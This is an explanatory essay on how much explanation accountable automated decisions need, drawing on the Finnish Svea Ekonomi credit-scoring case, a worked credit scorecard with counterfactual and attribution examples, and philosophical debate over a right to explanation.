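# How much explanation accountable AI decisions require, and what demands for full explainability cost

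## What are accountability and explanation?

Lenders, employers, hospitals and governments use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a visa. These models take in facts about a person and return a score or a recommendation. Often neither the person nor the official who acts on the result can tell how the facts led to it. Many lawmakers, philosophers and engineers have argued that nobody can properly answer for such a decision unless somebody can explain it. Whether they are right depends on what answering for a decision involves and what counts as explaining one.

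A Finnish case shows the difficulty. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked for a justification, the company first replied that none was required, and then that it had based the decision on a rating from a statistical scoring service. The man had no payment defaults on file, so the service scored him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, and neither the company nor the service considered his income. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, because poor credit records were more common among men and Finnish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

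To hold somebody to account, he needed to find out how the score worked. He also needed Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, and a tribunal, which in 2018 prohibited the practice and backed its decision with a conditional fine of €100,000.

### Accountability

Writers on AI have largely borrowed their definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether European Union officials and agencies were accountable, and he complained that the word had become a vague label for good intentions. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is owed the account, such as a court, regulator, auditor, parliament or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge the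 account, and the actor may face consequences.

Each part of the definition rules something out. A company that publishes whatever it likes about itself, whenever it likes, is under no obligation and so is not giving an account. Releasing documents to the world at large does not qualify either, since no particular body need examine them; for Bovens, transparency helps accountability along without amounting to it. Some theorists would leave consequences out of the definition. He keeps them, on the ground that the possibility of a penalty, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from merely passing on information. (He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone and still get wrongs put right.)

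He breaks the definition into a checklist of seven items, one of which is "to explain and justify". Even if Svea Ekonomi had sent its applicant a flawless explanation in July 2015, the other items would have been missing until the ombudsman and the tribunal supplied them.

People also use the word "accountability" more loosely. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy openness in an official or an organisation. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds both senses, and several others, in debates about AI, and thinks the participants often misunderstand each other as a result. He also notes that an actor can answer well to one forum and hardly at all to another. The World Bank, on the analysis he cites, is very accountable to the governments that authorise it but barely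 accountable to the people its decisions affect. A scoring firm could likewise answer to the lenders who buy its scores but never to the people it scores.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) argues that the debate about AI has treated opaque algorithms as the problem and transparency as the cure, while neglecting the social practice that would make anyone answer for their use. She draws a comparison with a collapsed bridge. Investigators who find that a beam failed go on to ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it wrongly, or somebody let too much weight onto the bridge. Each question concerns a known standard and a known party who had to meet it. Johnson found few such standards for algorithms. Designers had no clearly stated public norms for choosing data sets, weighting features or deciding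 when a model was accurate enough.

Johnson also amends Bovens's definition, which describes existing practices in which actor and forum agree that the actor owes an explanation. She adds that practices of accountability develop over time, partly because people demand explanations before anyone accepts that they are entitled to them. This fits the Finnish case. Svea Ekonomi first replied that it owed no explanation, but it would be strange to conclude that it was therefore not accountable. Even after the ruling, its country manager maintained that no outside body should define credit criteria. The company announced an appeal but did not file one.

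We also need to settle who the actor is. Lechterman reports the view of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders that an AI system can itself be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Johnson rejects this, arguing that an algorithm has no beliefs or obligations and cannot respond to questioning, so the actors have to be the people and organisations who design and use it. Her position seems better if the point of accountability is to restrain power, as she thinks it is, because deleting a scoring model does little to restrain a lender that can buy another. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), took the same line in practice when it reminded banks that they remain responsible for the lawfulness of their credit decisions even when an outside agency supplies the assessment.

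Written standards do not guarantee compliance, though. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had still not checked the criteria in their scoring models against equality law, eight years after the tribunal's ruling.

### Explanation and justification

Bovens puts explaining and justifying together, but *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. An explanation describes how a decision came about and succeeds when the recipient understands, while a justification gives reasons why the decision was acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, a lender refuses an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%. Citing the ratio explains the refusal. To justify it, the lender also has to say that a consumer-credit rule forbids loans above that ratio,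 and that the rule exists to keep borrowers from taking on more debt than they can afford.

An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is indefensible. "You scored too low because you are a man who speaks Finnish and lives in the countryside" accurately described what happened to the Finnish applicant, and those same reasons were the case against the lender.

Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification by whether it convinces the person who receives it. This test is risky on its own, because a persuasive lender can win acceptance for an unlawful score and a disappointed applicant can reject a good reason. They draw on a theory of argument that requires *reasoned* acceptance, which helps somewhat. It is safer to define justification as defending a decision or a system by appeal to a law, a policy or a principle of fairness. A forum can then check whether that norm exists and whether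 the decision meets it.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) take justification to concern the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it might be applied to. It covers whether the model is reliable, whether it works about equally well for different groups, and whether the quantity it predicts is a good proxy for what the institution cares about. A system-level justification is a public defence of a system's purpose, design choices and effects. Huang and Grote assign the work of producing it to developers, auditors and the institutions that use the model, since ordinary people cannot be expected to run statistical tests. When a single decision is contested, however, the burden of finding the error falls on the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

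Both tasks depend on someone having kept the evidence. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. Keeping records is a more mundane requirement than explainability, but institutions still fail to meet it. The 2026 Finnish review found lenders that did not keep their creditworthiness documents even for the duration of the loan.

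### Disclosure and the kinds of opacity

People often describe two further demands as demands for explanation. Full disclosure means releasing everything that makes up a model, including its code, its training data and its parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Full explainability means giving a complete and understandable account of how the model produces its outputs. An institution can fully disclose a model without coming close to fully explaining it. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit released the code of its content moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

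An opaque model is one whose workings people cannot follow. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The workings may be visible, but most people lack the technical training to read them. Or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates, in which case even technical training does not help much.

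Each of these needs a different remedy. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. If applicants lack the expertise to understand the material, an auditor or an advice service can interpret it for them. Neither disclosure nor ordinary expert help achieves much when the problem is the model's complexity. The options then are to build a simpler model, approximate the complex one, or judge it by its results.

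The Finnish score was opaque only in the first way, through secrecy. It assigned points according to how common poor credit records were in various groups, a method anyone could follow once they knew of it. A second authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman, dealt with that secrecy directly. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* says the Ombudsman ordered the company to give a complainant information on the logic of its automated decision. The wording about logic comes from European data protection law, and the EU's highest court had to interpret it in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

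### One refusal, explained several ways

An invented scorecard makes the main forms of explanation concrete. Suppose a lender uses this rule:

Score = 2 × income (in €10,000s) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores 6 or more. An applicant earns €20,000, has one missed payment on file and has lived at her address for three years. She scores 4 − 3 + 3 = 4, so the lender refuses her.

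The rule is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) lists the properties that make a model easy to interpret: each input changes the output at a constant rate, raising a given input always moves the output in the same direction, and there are few inputs. The scorecard has all of these. Anyone who has the formula can work out every decision the lender makes with it, so disclosing the formula is nearly the same as explaining the model.

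The lender might prefer to send her something shorter. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the form for automated decisions, with the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got a loan on £45,000. Two counterfactuals for the scorecard are:

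- With an income of €30,000 and everything else the same, she would have scored 6 − 3 + 3 = 6, and the lender would have approved her.
- With no missed payment and everything else the same, she would have scored 4 − 0 + 3 = 7, and the lender would have approved her.

Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but someone has to choose a measure of distance to decide whether €10,000 of income is a smaller change than one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open and suggest that giving people several counterfactuals will often be more informative than giving one.

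The choice matters because people want explanations for different purposes. Wachter and colleagues name three: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Philosophers call the last of these recourse. The income counterfactual serves recourse, since she can look for better-paid work. But suppose she made every payment on time and the missed payment on her file is a clerical error. If the lender sends only the income counterfactual, she may spend a year trying to earn more and never learn that her file is wrong. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about using counterfactuals to contest decisions because they are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

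The Finnish case raises a related problem. The tribunal found it remarkable that the applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman. That counterfactual proved discrimination, but it is useless as advice. A tool that generates counterfactuals for recourse would omit it, because such a tool would sensibly leave out anything an applicant cannot change.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output, which requires a reference applicant for comparison. If the reference applicant earns €30,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for four years, their score is 6 − 0 + 4 = 10. For an additive rule like this one, each input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that input.

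| Input | Applicant | Reference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Years at address | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Score | 4 | 10 | | −6 |

The attributions add up to −6, the difference between her score and the reference score. In this comparison, the missed payment lowered her score the most. Another reference applicant, who earns €20,000, has missed no payments and has been at the same address for six years, also scores 10. Compared with this applicant, her attributions are 0 for income, −3 for the missed payment and −3 for the address. Her income is no longer a reason for the refusal, although nothing about her or the rule has changed.

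All of this was easy because the rule has only three weights. Real systems may have billions of parameters, and inputs that interact in ways no single weight captures, so nobody can read the reasons for a decision from them as they could from a scorecard. Instead, people can use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output constructed afterwards. Many attribution methods divide the credit among inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to an applicant's details, collects the model's answer to each, and fits a simple linear rule to the results. The rule looks much like the scorecard, but Tajouri and colleagues caution that it describes how a stand-in model behaves for cases close to one applicant, and need not reflect the original model's overall logic. Counterfactuals need even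 less access, since anyone who can submit altered inputs and see the answers can search for one.

So an applicant can receive an explanation of a model that nobody understands, and two questions about accountability follow.

The Finnish case gives some reason to doubt that seeing inside the model is necessary. The lender was condemned because it used sex, language, age and residence in place of the man's own finances, and because a different sex or language would have reversed the result. An investigator who knew the inputs could have shown the reversal by submitting altered applications, without learning how the service computed its points. However, Johnson grants that people who cannot tell how a system works will struggle to know that it is safe in all circumstances or free of bias, and that the available tests are not foolproof.

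Explanation is not sufficient for accountability. The refused applicant can see every weight in the scorecard, but she cannot learn from it whether three points is a fair penalty for a missed payment, whether she really missed the payment on her file, or who would have to listen if she objected.

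## Is a person owed an explanation of a decision about them?

Suppose the lender in the scorecard example refuses the applicant without explaining why. Even if the score is correct and the refusal lawful, philosophers disagree about whether the lender has wronged her, and those who think it has disagree about why. This question is separate from whether the law requires the lender to explain its decision. It is also separate from whether an explanation would benefit her, since people can benefit from things they have no right to.

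### The argument from self-advocacy

Much of the debate responds to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) opens with Josef K. of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and executes without telling him the charge. He does not know the rules, so he could not have set out to obey them, and he cannot show that the court has made a mistake. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., where the school system began using a complex proprietary model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

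Her argument runs as follows:

1. A limit on what decision-makers may do counts as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, protects that interest better than the alternatives would, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have such an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within the rules.
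3. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.

On this account, a burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. The people whose objections count include the lender, other applicants, and those who have to read the explanations.

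Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, but most of the debate concerns what people can do under existing rules. They can look forward and plan, which includes seeking recourse, and they can look back and correct errors, such as the clerical error on the scorecard applicant's file. Vredenburgh thinks planning depends on correction, because it makes little sense to spend years working towards a loan or a job if a mistake can undo the effort and nobody will fix it. Huang and Grote propose a modest threshold for the information people need to correct errors. It is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so triggers a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision.

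Vredenburgh thinks a person's interest in an explanation becomes weighty only when those at the top of an institution set rules and hold knowledge that the people below them lack, and those people have no real option of staying out. Private firms can qualify if they distribute goods that matter for justice, as a bank plausibly does. A restaurant that turns away a customer does not qualify.

She is also fairly undemanding about what people should receive. A *normative* explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or applying it (Tajouri and colleagues would call this a justification). A *causal* explanation gives the rule and generalisations about what people can do to meet it, such as what tends to help borrowers repay. Neither explains how a model arrived at a particular output. She also distinguishes her proposal from the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues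 recommend.

Kyle Behm's case challenges the premise that people need explanations, and not just evidence. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in the United States, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. No employer explained anything to him, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination, and the leaked score was enough for him to file a complaint with the federal employment regulator.

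Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. Somebody who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer uses the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. This is a good reply, but it supports the need for expert help at least as much as the need for explanations. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that an applicant whose lender cites a short credit history and high debts understands the decision but still lacks the means to show that it was wrong. The paper proposes rights to evidence instead. In practice, explanation and evidence each seem to need the other. The scorecard applicant needs the explanation to know that she should check the payment recorded as missed, and a bank statement to prove that she made it.

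Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about cost. Simple explanations may leave out what a person needs to act, but detailed ones are too hard for most people to use, and tailoring them to each person would cost institutions too much. Her solution is to require only a high-level description of the rules and to give people free access to experts who can interpret it.

The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. People with seasonal work earned a lot in some fortnights and almost nothing in others, so the algorithm credited them with income they did not have in the lean periods and issued mistaken debt notices. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the system had handled their own file.

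Her example from Indiana is less straightforward. The state piloted automated decisions on welfare eligibility, and people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker, who would have told them which document was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign. They could not have learned this from a description of the rules, so the free expert has to supply facts about the individual case, and the institution has to keep those facts and hand them over.

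Vredenburgh argues that how much explanation an institution owes depends on the stakes. When the stakes are low, the right to an explanation does not apply. When an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, it may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes valuable benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. So even the leading defence of the right stops well short of requiring an explanation for every automated decision.

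### Power, consent, autonomy and consideration

Other philosophers argue for a duty to explain without relying on self-advocacy, but not all of their arguments imply that the explanation is owed to the person the decision is about.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the one-way ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He argues that those who use computer systems to govern others must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the power is legitimate and in the right hands. He imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables by secret random selection and keeps no record, so none of them can prove their status to anyone they confront. Lazar concludes that the town has not given them authority, because authority partly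 consists in people being able to recognise it.

If this is right, governing institutions must be *able* to explain their decisions, though they need not explain each one. They owe this mainly to the political community. Lazar even allows that when a decision was substantively justified, the person it affects may often have no valid complaint that power was exercised illegitimately, though her fellow citizens still do. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view as requiring that the community see that the training data are appropriate evidence and that the decision process is robust. This is a demand to justify the system as a whole. The scorecard applicant can make this demand as a citizen, but it gives her little claim to a letter about her own loan.

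Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the duty to explain on the relationship between a company and its users. When a user accepts a company's terms, she lets it use her data on the basis of an explanation given in advance. But a company that uses machine learning cannot say in advance everything its system will infer, or how the system will change with new data. Kim and Routledge argue that her consent is therefore incomplete unless the company also gives her grounds to trust it about what neither of them can foresee. The company provides those grounds by being ready to explain itself afterwards. People it harms or wrongs can demand a *remedial* explanation, and anyone whose data it continues to use can ask for an *updating* explanation to decide whether to keep trusting it.

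Kim and Routledge discuss a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think Apple would still have owed her an explanation if it had raised her limit, because without a specific account of what happened she cannot tell what needs putting right or who should do it, and because a genuine apology includes an explanation.

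The argument fits companies better than states. Kim and Routledge concede that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or can justifiably be skipped. A tax office does not ask for consent, and Vredenburgh's case is strongest for compulsory institutions like this. Kim and Routledge's claim that explanation is *unique* in giving assurance also looks too strong. An independent auditor with the power to order compensation might reassure users more than a company's own explanation.

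The argument from personal autonomy is the closest to Vredenburgh's. Bram Vaassen, in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), argues that opaque systems can prevent people from shaping their lives around their own goals, because people cannot tell what the outcomes depend on. An explanation can help even when the person cannot change the outcome. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that rejects a request because of a pre-existing condition. The patient cannot get rid of the condition, but once she knows the reason she can try another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. Taylor accepts that this is a real benefit, but she rejects the usual conclusion, as discussed below.

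In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) focus on how an institution treats a person's case rather than on what she can do with information. They argue that decision-makers owe people due consideration, both in weighing the evidence and in deciding how to act on it. Their discussion of evidence covers accuracy, the neglect of available evidence and the use of morally inadmissible evidence.

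The Finnish lender, which ignored the applicant's income and counted his sex and mother tongue against him, is a good example. On this view, it wronged him by scoring him that way, whatever it told him afterwards. Opacity still counts against a system, because a lender that doesn't know how its model uses the evidence can't easily claim to have considered anyone properly. But the remedy is a better way of deciding, and an explanation would mainly help the applicant discover that he needs that remedy.

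### Whether a machine has reasons to give

Taylor objects that the explanations people want may not exist. She accepts Vredenburgh's test for a right and considers what would satisfy someone asking for an explanation. One can at least partly explain an event by naming a *difference-maker*, a factor without which it would not have happened. If a lender tells a mortgage applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference, she might reasonably want to know why loan history matters. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may matter only because it goes along with being affluent, in which case the lender is entrenching an existing inequality.

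To judge whether the refusal was fair, the person refused needs the reason behind the factor. Reasons in this sense belong to agents with motives, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system for them is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor also objects that it may not be possible to reliably identify even the difference-makers in complex models, and that a serious right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers.

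On difference-makers, defenders can cite Huang and Grote, who note that counterfactual explanations can identify them under certain conditions. On reasons, Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation structured roughly like those we give for human action can often help people assess whether an automated decision is justified, even if it leaves out much of the system's logic.

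A simpler reply is to ask the lender for its reasons. Taylor considers this and says that companies usually keep their reasons hidden too, but a right to explanation would be a right to have them disclosed. The harder version of her worry is that the lender may never have had a reason for counting loan history, because the training process picked up the correlation by itself. Even so, somebody at the lender chose to include loan history in the data and to keep the model after testing it, and they can defend those choices or admit that they have no defence. Taylor's argument therefore defeats a right to the machine's reasons but does little to defeat a right to the institution's reasons.

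Taylor proposes evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. In her view, if a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that justifies a political response, and nobody has to establish the reasons behind it. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what men feel. Taylor leaves open how well outcomes can protect individual autonomy, which is the proposal's weakest point. A regulator could find that a lender's refusals were accurate overall and even-handed across every group, and the applicant with the clerical error on her file would still have no loan. Evaluating outcomes is a good way to protect groups, but someone would have to check her file to find the error.

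### Decisions without fixed criteria

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, challenge the self-advocacy argument on its own terms. An explanation can help people advocate for themselves only if it is *reliable*, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and *verifiable*, meaning that someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way.

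Consider a publisher hiring an editor to start a new list of books. Before the interviews the panel draws up a scorecard covering experience, sales and references, and Ana comes out on top. Then Ben, in his interview, describes a group of readers whom the publisher has overlooked. The panel realises that noticing such readers matters more than anything on its scorecard. Ana asks for an explanation that she can use, and the panel has some unattractive options:

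- It can stick to the scorecard and hire Ana. Every candidate can then check a true explanation of the result, but the publisher gets the weaker editor.
- It can hire Ben and tell Ana that his references were better. She can check a claim about references, but it is not why she lost, and she may spend a year collecting better ones.
- It can hire Ben and truthfully tell her that he understood the opportunity better. She has no way to check this, and a panel that had simply liked his accent could have sent her the same sentence.

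Cordasco and Véliz think AI systems face a similar trade-off. An employer might train a model on thousands of past careers and find that it predicts success from combinations of traits that nobody wrote down. Restricting the model to a published list of traits would make its decisions easier to check but might make them worse. Suppose hiring from the list produces a good editor six times out of ten, and the unrestricted method seven times. Over a hundred hirings, requiring checkable explanations would mean ten fewer good appointments. Some people, like Ben, would lose jobs they would have done well. Vredenburgh's test requires that the arrangement be justifiable to each person, including Ben. How often real systems face such a trade-off is an empirical question.

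For decisions of this kind, the objection succeeds. It even undermines the forward-looking use of an explanation, since nobody can tell Ana how to become a candidate the panel has not yet imagined. But the panel's claim to have chosen accurately is also hard to check, so an employer that gives no verifiable reasons should at least have a record showing that its judgement is good.

The objection does not apply to every decision. Legislators decide in advance who qualifies for a welfare payment, so officials have no criteria to discover. Publishing the Australian debt formula would not have made it less accurate. Credit decisions fall in between, because a lender knows it wants to be repaid but has to learn what predicts repayment. Vredenburgh had already left open how far fairness requires explanations in the labour market, so the objection weakens her argument less than it might seem to.

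Cordasco and Véliz think employers sometimes owe a "thick" explanation (roughly, one full enough for the applicant to check and use) on grounds of legality, fairness or trust rather than self-advocacy. In the publisher's case, employment law might require reasons, Ana might have evidence that the panel marked down women, or the publisher might have promised every finalist an honest account. Behm could probably claim an explanation on grounds of fairness.

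### Whether explanation is the best means

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the broadest case against the right. They examine three versions of it: a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (the idea that those in power must justify their rules on terms citizens can reasonably accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They argue that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the benefits they are meant to provide.

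The scorecard applicant may get her loan without any explanation of the formula if the lender lets applicants inspect their records and promptly removes mistakes. When a model has billions of parameters, it may be impossible to explain even one output completely. Testing a lender's decisions across thousands of applicants will show more about whether it treats men and women differently than any letter to one applicant.

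The objection that explanation is impossible is weakest against the modest version of the right, since an institution can describe its rules and give its reasons without a full account of the model. The objection that other means work better is more serious, because Vredenburgh's argument requires that explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do. It therefore gives no right to an explanation for a purpose that an audit or a correction procedure serves better.

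Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and natural science policy. In medicine, for example, Taylor reports the philosopher Alex London's point that doctors make many well-supported recommendations that nobody can explain well. If patients can reasonably take a drug because trials show that it works, it is not obvious why borrowers should expect more from a well-tested credit model.

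One difference is that a trial shows how a treatment performs across many patients, and a borrower who disputes her record is not asking about performance across many borrowers. Another is that her interests and the lender's may conflict. In any case, the charge of a double standard misses Vredenburgh, who applies the right to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms. (This does make the right more expensive, which is Taylor's complaint about scrutiny again.)

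Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure an important good, for instance when nothing else would catch an unjustified decision about an individual. But they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

This is probably the main point of disagreement, and the rarity of such cases does not settle it. The applicant with the clerical error does not know she is one of the exceptions until she learns that a missed payment counted against her. If only wrongly refused applicants could demand explanations, they would have to prove the error before receiving the information that would reveal it. By the same logic, we accept that people accused of misconduct should get a hearing even if most of them turn out to be guilty.

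How rare the exceptions are also depends on what other safeguards exist. Explanations will reveal few additional errors where people can inspect their files, appeal to an independent body and rely on regular audits. Without those safeguards, explanations may be the only way to find errors, although Vredenburgh concedes that people cannot use an explanation to get a decision overturned if there is no appeals process.

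People do not seem to have a general right to an explanation of every decision that affects them, and the case for routine, checkable explanations is weak for open-ended choices like the publisher's. Evidence of unfair treatment can still create a duty to explain, which is roughly how Vredenburgh describes US discrimination law. A person has a much stronger claim to an explanation when an institution they cannot avoid makes a high-stakes decision about them by criteria it could state in advance. The scorecard lender could meet that claim with a one-page letter giving the formula, the facts it used about her, its reason for taking off three points for a missed payment, and an address for objections.

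## What should be disclosed, and to whom?

A letter giving the formula, the facts and the lender's reasons might satisfy the refused applicant, but it would not show a regulator how the lender treats thousands of other people, or show a court whose fault a mistake was. Proposals about what institutions should disclose differ largely because they concern disclosure to different forums.

### The human standard

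One proposal is to ask of a machine roughly what we already ask of a person. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at when American law and custom require people to explain themselves. They found little consistency about when people owe an explanation, but a good deal about what it has to contain. It should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of these questions:

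- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

The scorecard lender can answer all three questions. The missed payment counted heavily against the applicant, and she would have got the loan without it. A neighbour with the same income, who had also lived at her own address for three years, got a loan because she had no missed payments. The lender can give such answers without following a model's internal calculations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think engineers can generally build AI systems that supply them, though doing so is sometimes burdensome.

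Explaining decisions takes time and effort, which also limits when anyone owes an explanation. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that we expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, it would be useful to know about an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. Reasons for suspicion include unreliable inputs, a baffling result, and a decision-maker who could gain by deciding badly. The three conditions are matters of degree, so we need less evidence of error to expect an explanation when there is a serious injury that somebody could put right.

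Requiring grounds for suspicion is a problem for the applicant with the clerical error, who has no reason to suspect one until she sees her file. The best way to cover her is probably to always count the lender's incentives as grounds for suspicion, since a lender loses little by turning away one good customer and so has little reason to look for such mistakes.

The forum here is the person affected, or a court or agency hearing her complaint, and it can use the answers to contest the decision or assign blame. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate about constitutional law, gives a further reason to keep the human standard for public bodies. An agency that must explain an AI-supported decision as it would any other remains fully responsible for it, and people can question the agency in ordinary language.

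In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords went further, saying that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard. They support a right to explanation but object to making an explanation of a system's inner workings the ideal, since people could not meet that ideal either. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds, by how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one. A loan officer who decided this way might afterwards sincerely blame the applicant's income.

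Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels for explaining behaviour: physical, design, and beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. Those reasons explain her decision well, and a description of her brain states would not explain it better. Zerilli and colleagues argue that officials and judges give reasons of the same kind. They conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should also identify the few factors that mattered and leave out the engineering.

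Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a stricter standard for machines in some situations. They argue that when an artefact malfunctions because of a technical detail, we need a design-level explanation to understand what went wrong. Suppose the lender's software reads a blank income field as zero. "The system refused you because your income was too low" is the kind of explanation we accept from people, but it would hide the fault. They also briefly mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency.

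Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask who is receiving the explanation. Zerilli and colleagues are more convincing about what to tell the applicant, who would gain nothing from seeing the software's code. Günther and Kasirzadeh are more convincing about what an engineer or inspector needs. A fault in the software harms everyone who leaves the field blank, whereas a loan officer's prejudice harms only the people who come to her desk. Zerilli and colleagues also say that a model's bad data is in principle easier to correct than a person's ingrained prejudice. If they are right, examining a model is more worthwhile than examining a loan officer's thinking, which is a reason for a double standard.

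### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives the decision subject something she can use without opening the model. Wachter and colleagues turn the search for the smallest sufficient change into a formula. Let x be the applicant's details, f the model, y′ the result she wanted and d a measure of distance. The counterfactual is the altered set of details x′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

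Wachter and colleagues write it in a form that suits a computer search:

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the altered application is from the wanted result, and d measures how much the application has changed. The search gradually raises λ, which gives the squared term more weight, until it finds the nearest application that the model would approve.

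Everything then depends on d. One option that Wachter and colleagues tried is to divide the change in each input by the typical spread of that input among applicants, and add up the results. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose the spread is €12,500 for income and one for missed payments. In one town people differ by about four years in how long they have lived at their address, and in another by about one year. The refused applicant has three ways to reach approval by changing a single input:

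| Change | Distance, first town | Distance, second town |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No missed payment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two more years at her address | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A lender would tell her to stay where she is for two years if it used data from the first town, and to earn more if it used data from the second. Neither answer would mention the missed payment, which is the entry she most needs to check.

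Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that whoever selects the counterfactual gains power over the person who receives it. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual makes the recipient more able to get what she wants. But it gives her so little information that she has to take it on authority, and if she badly needs the result, she has little choice but to obey.

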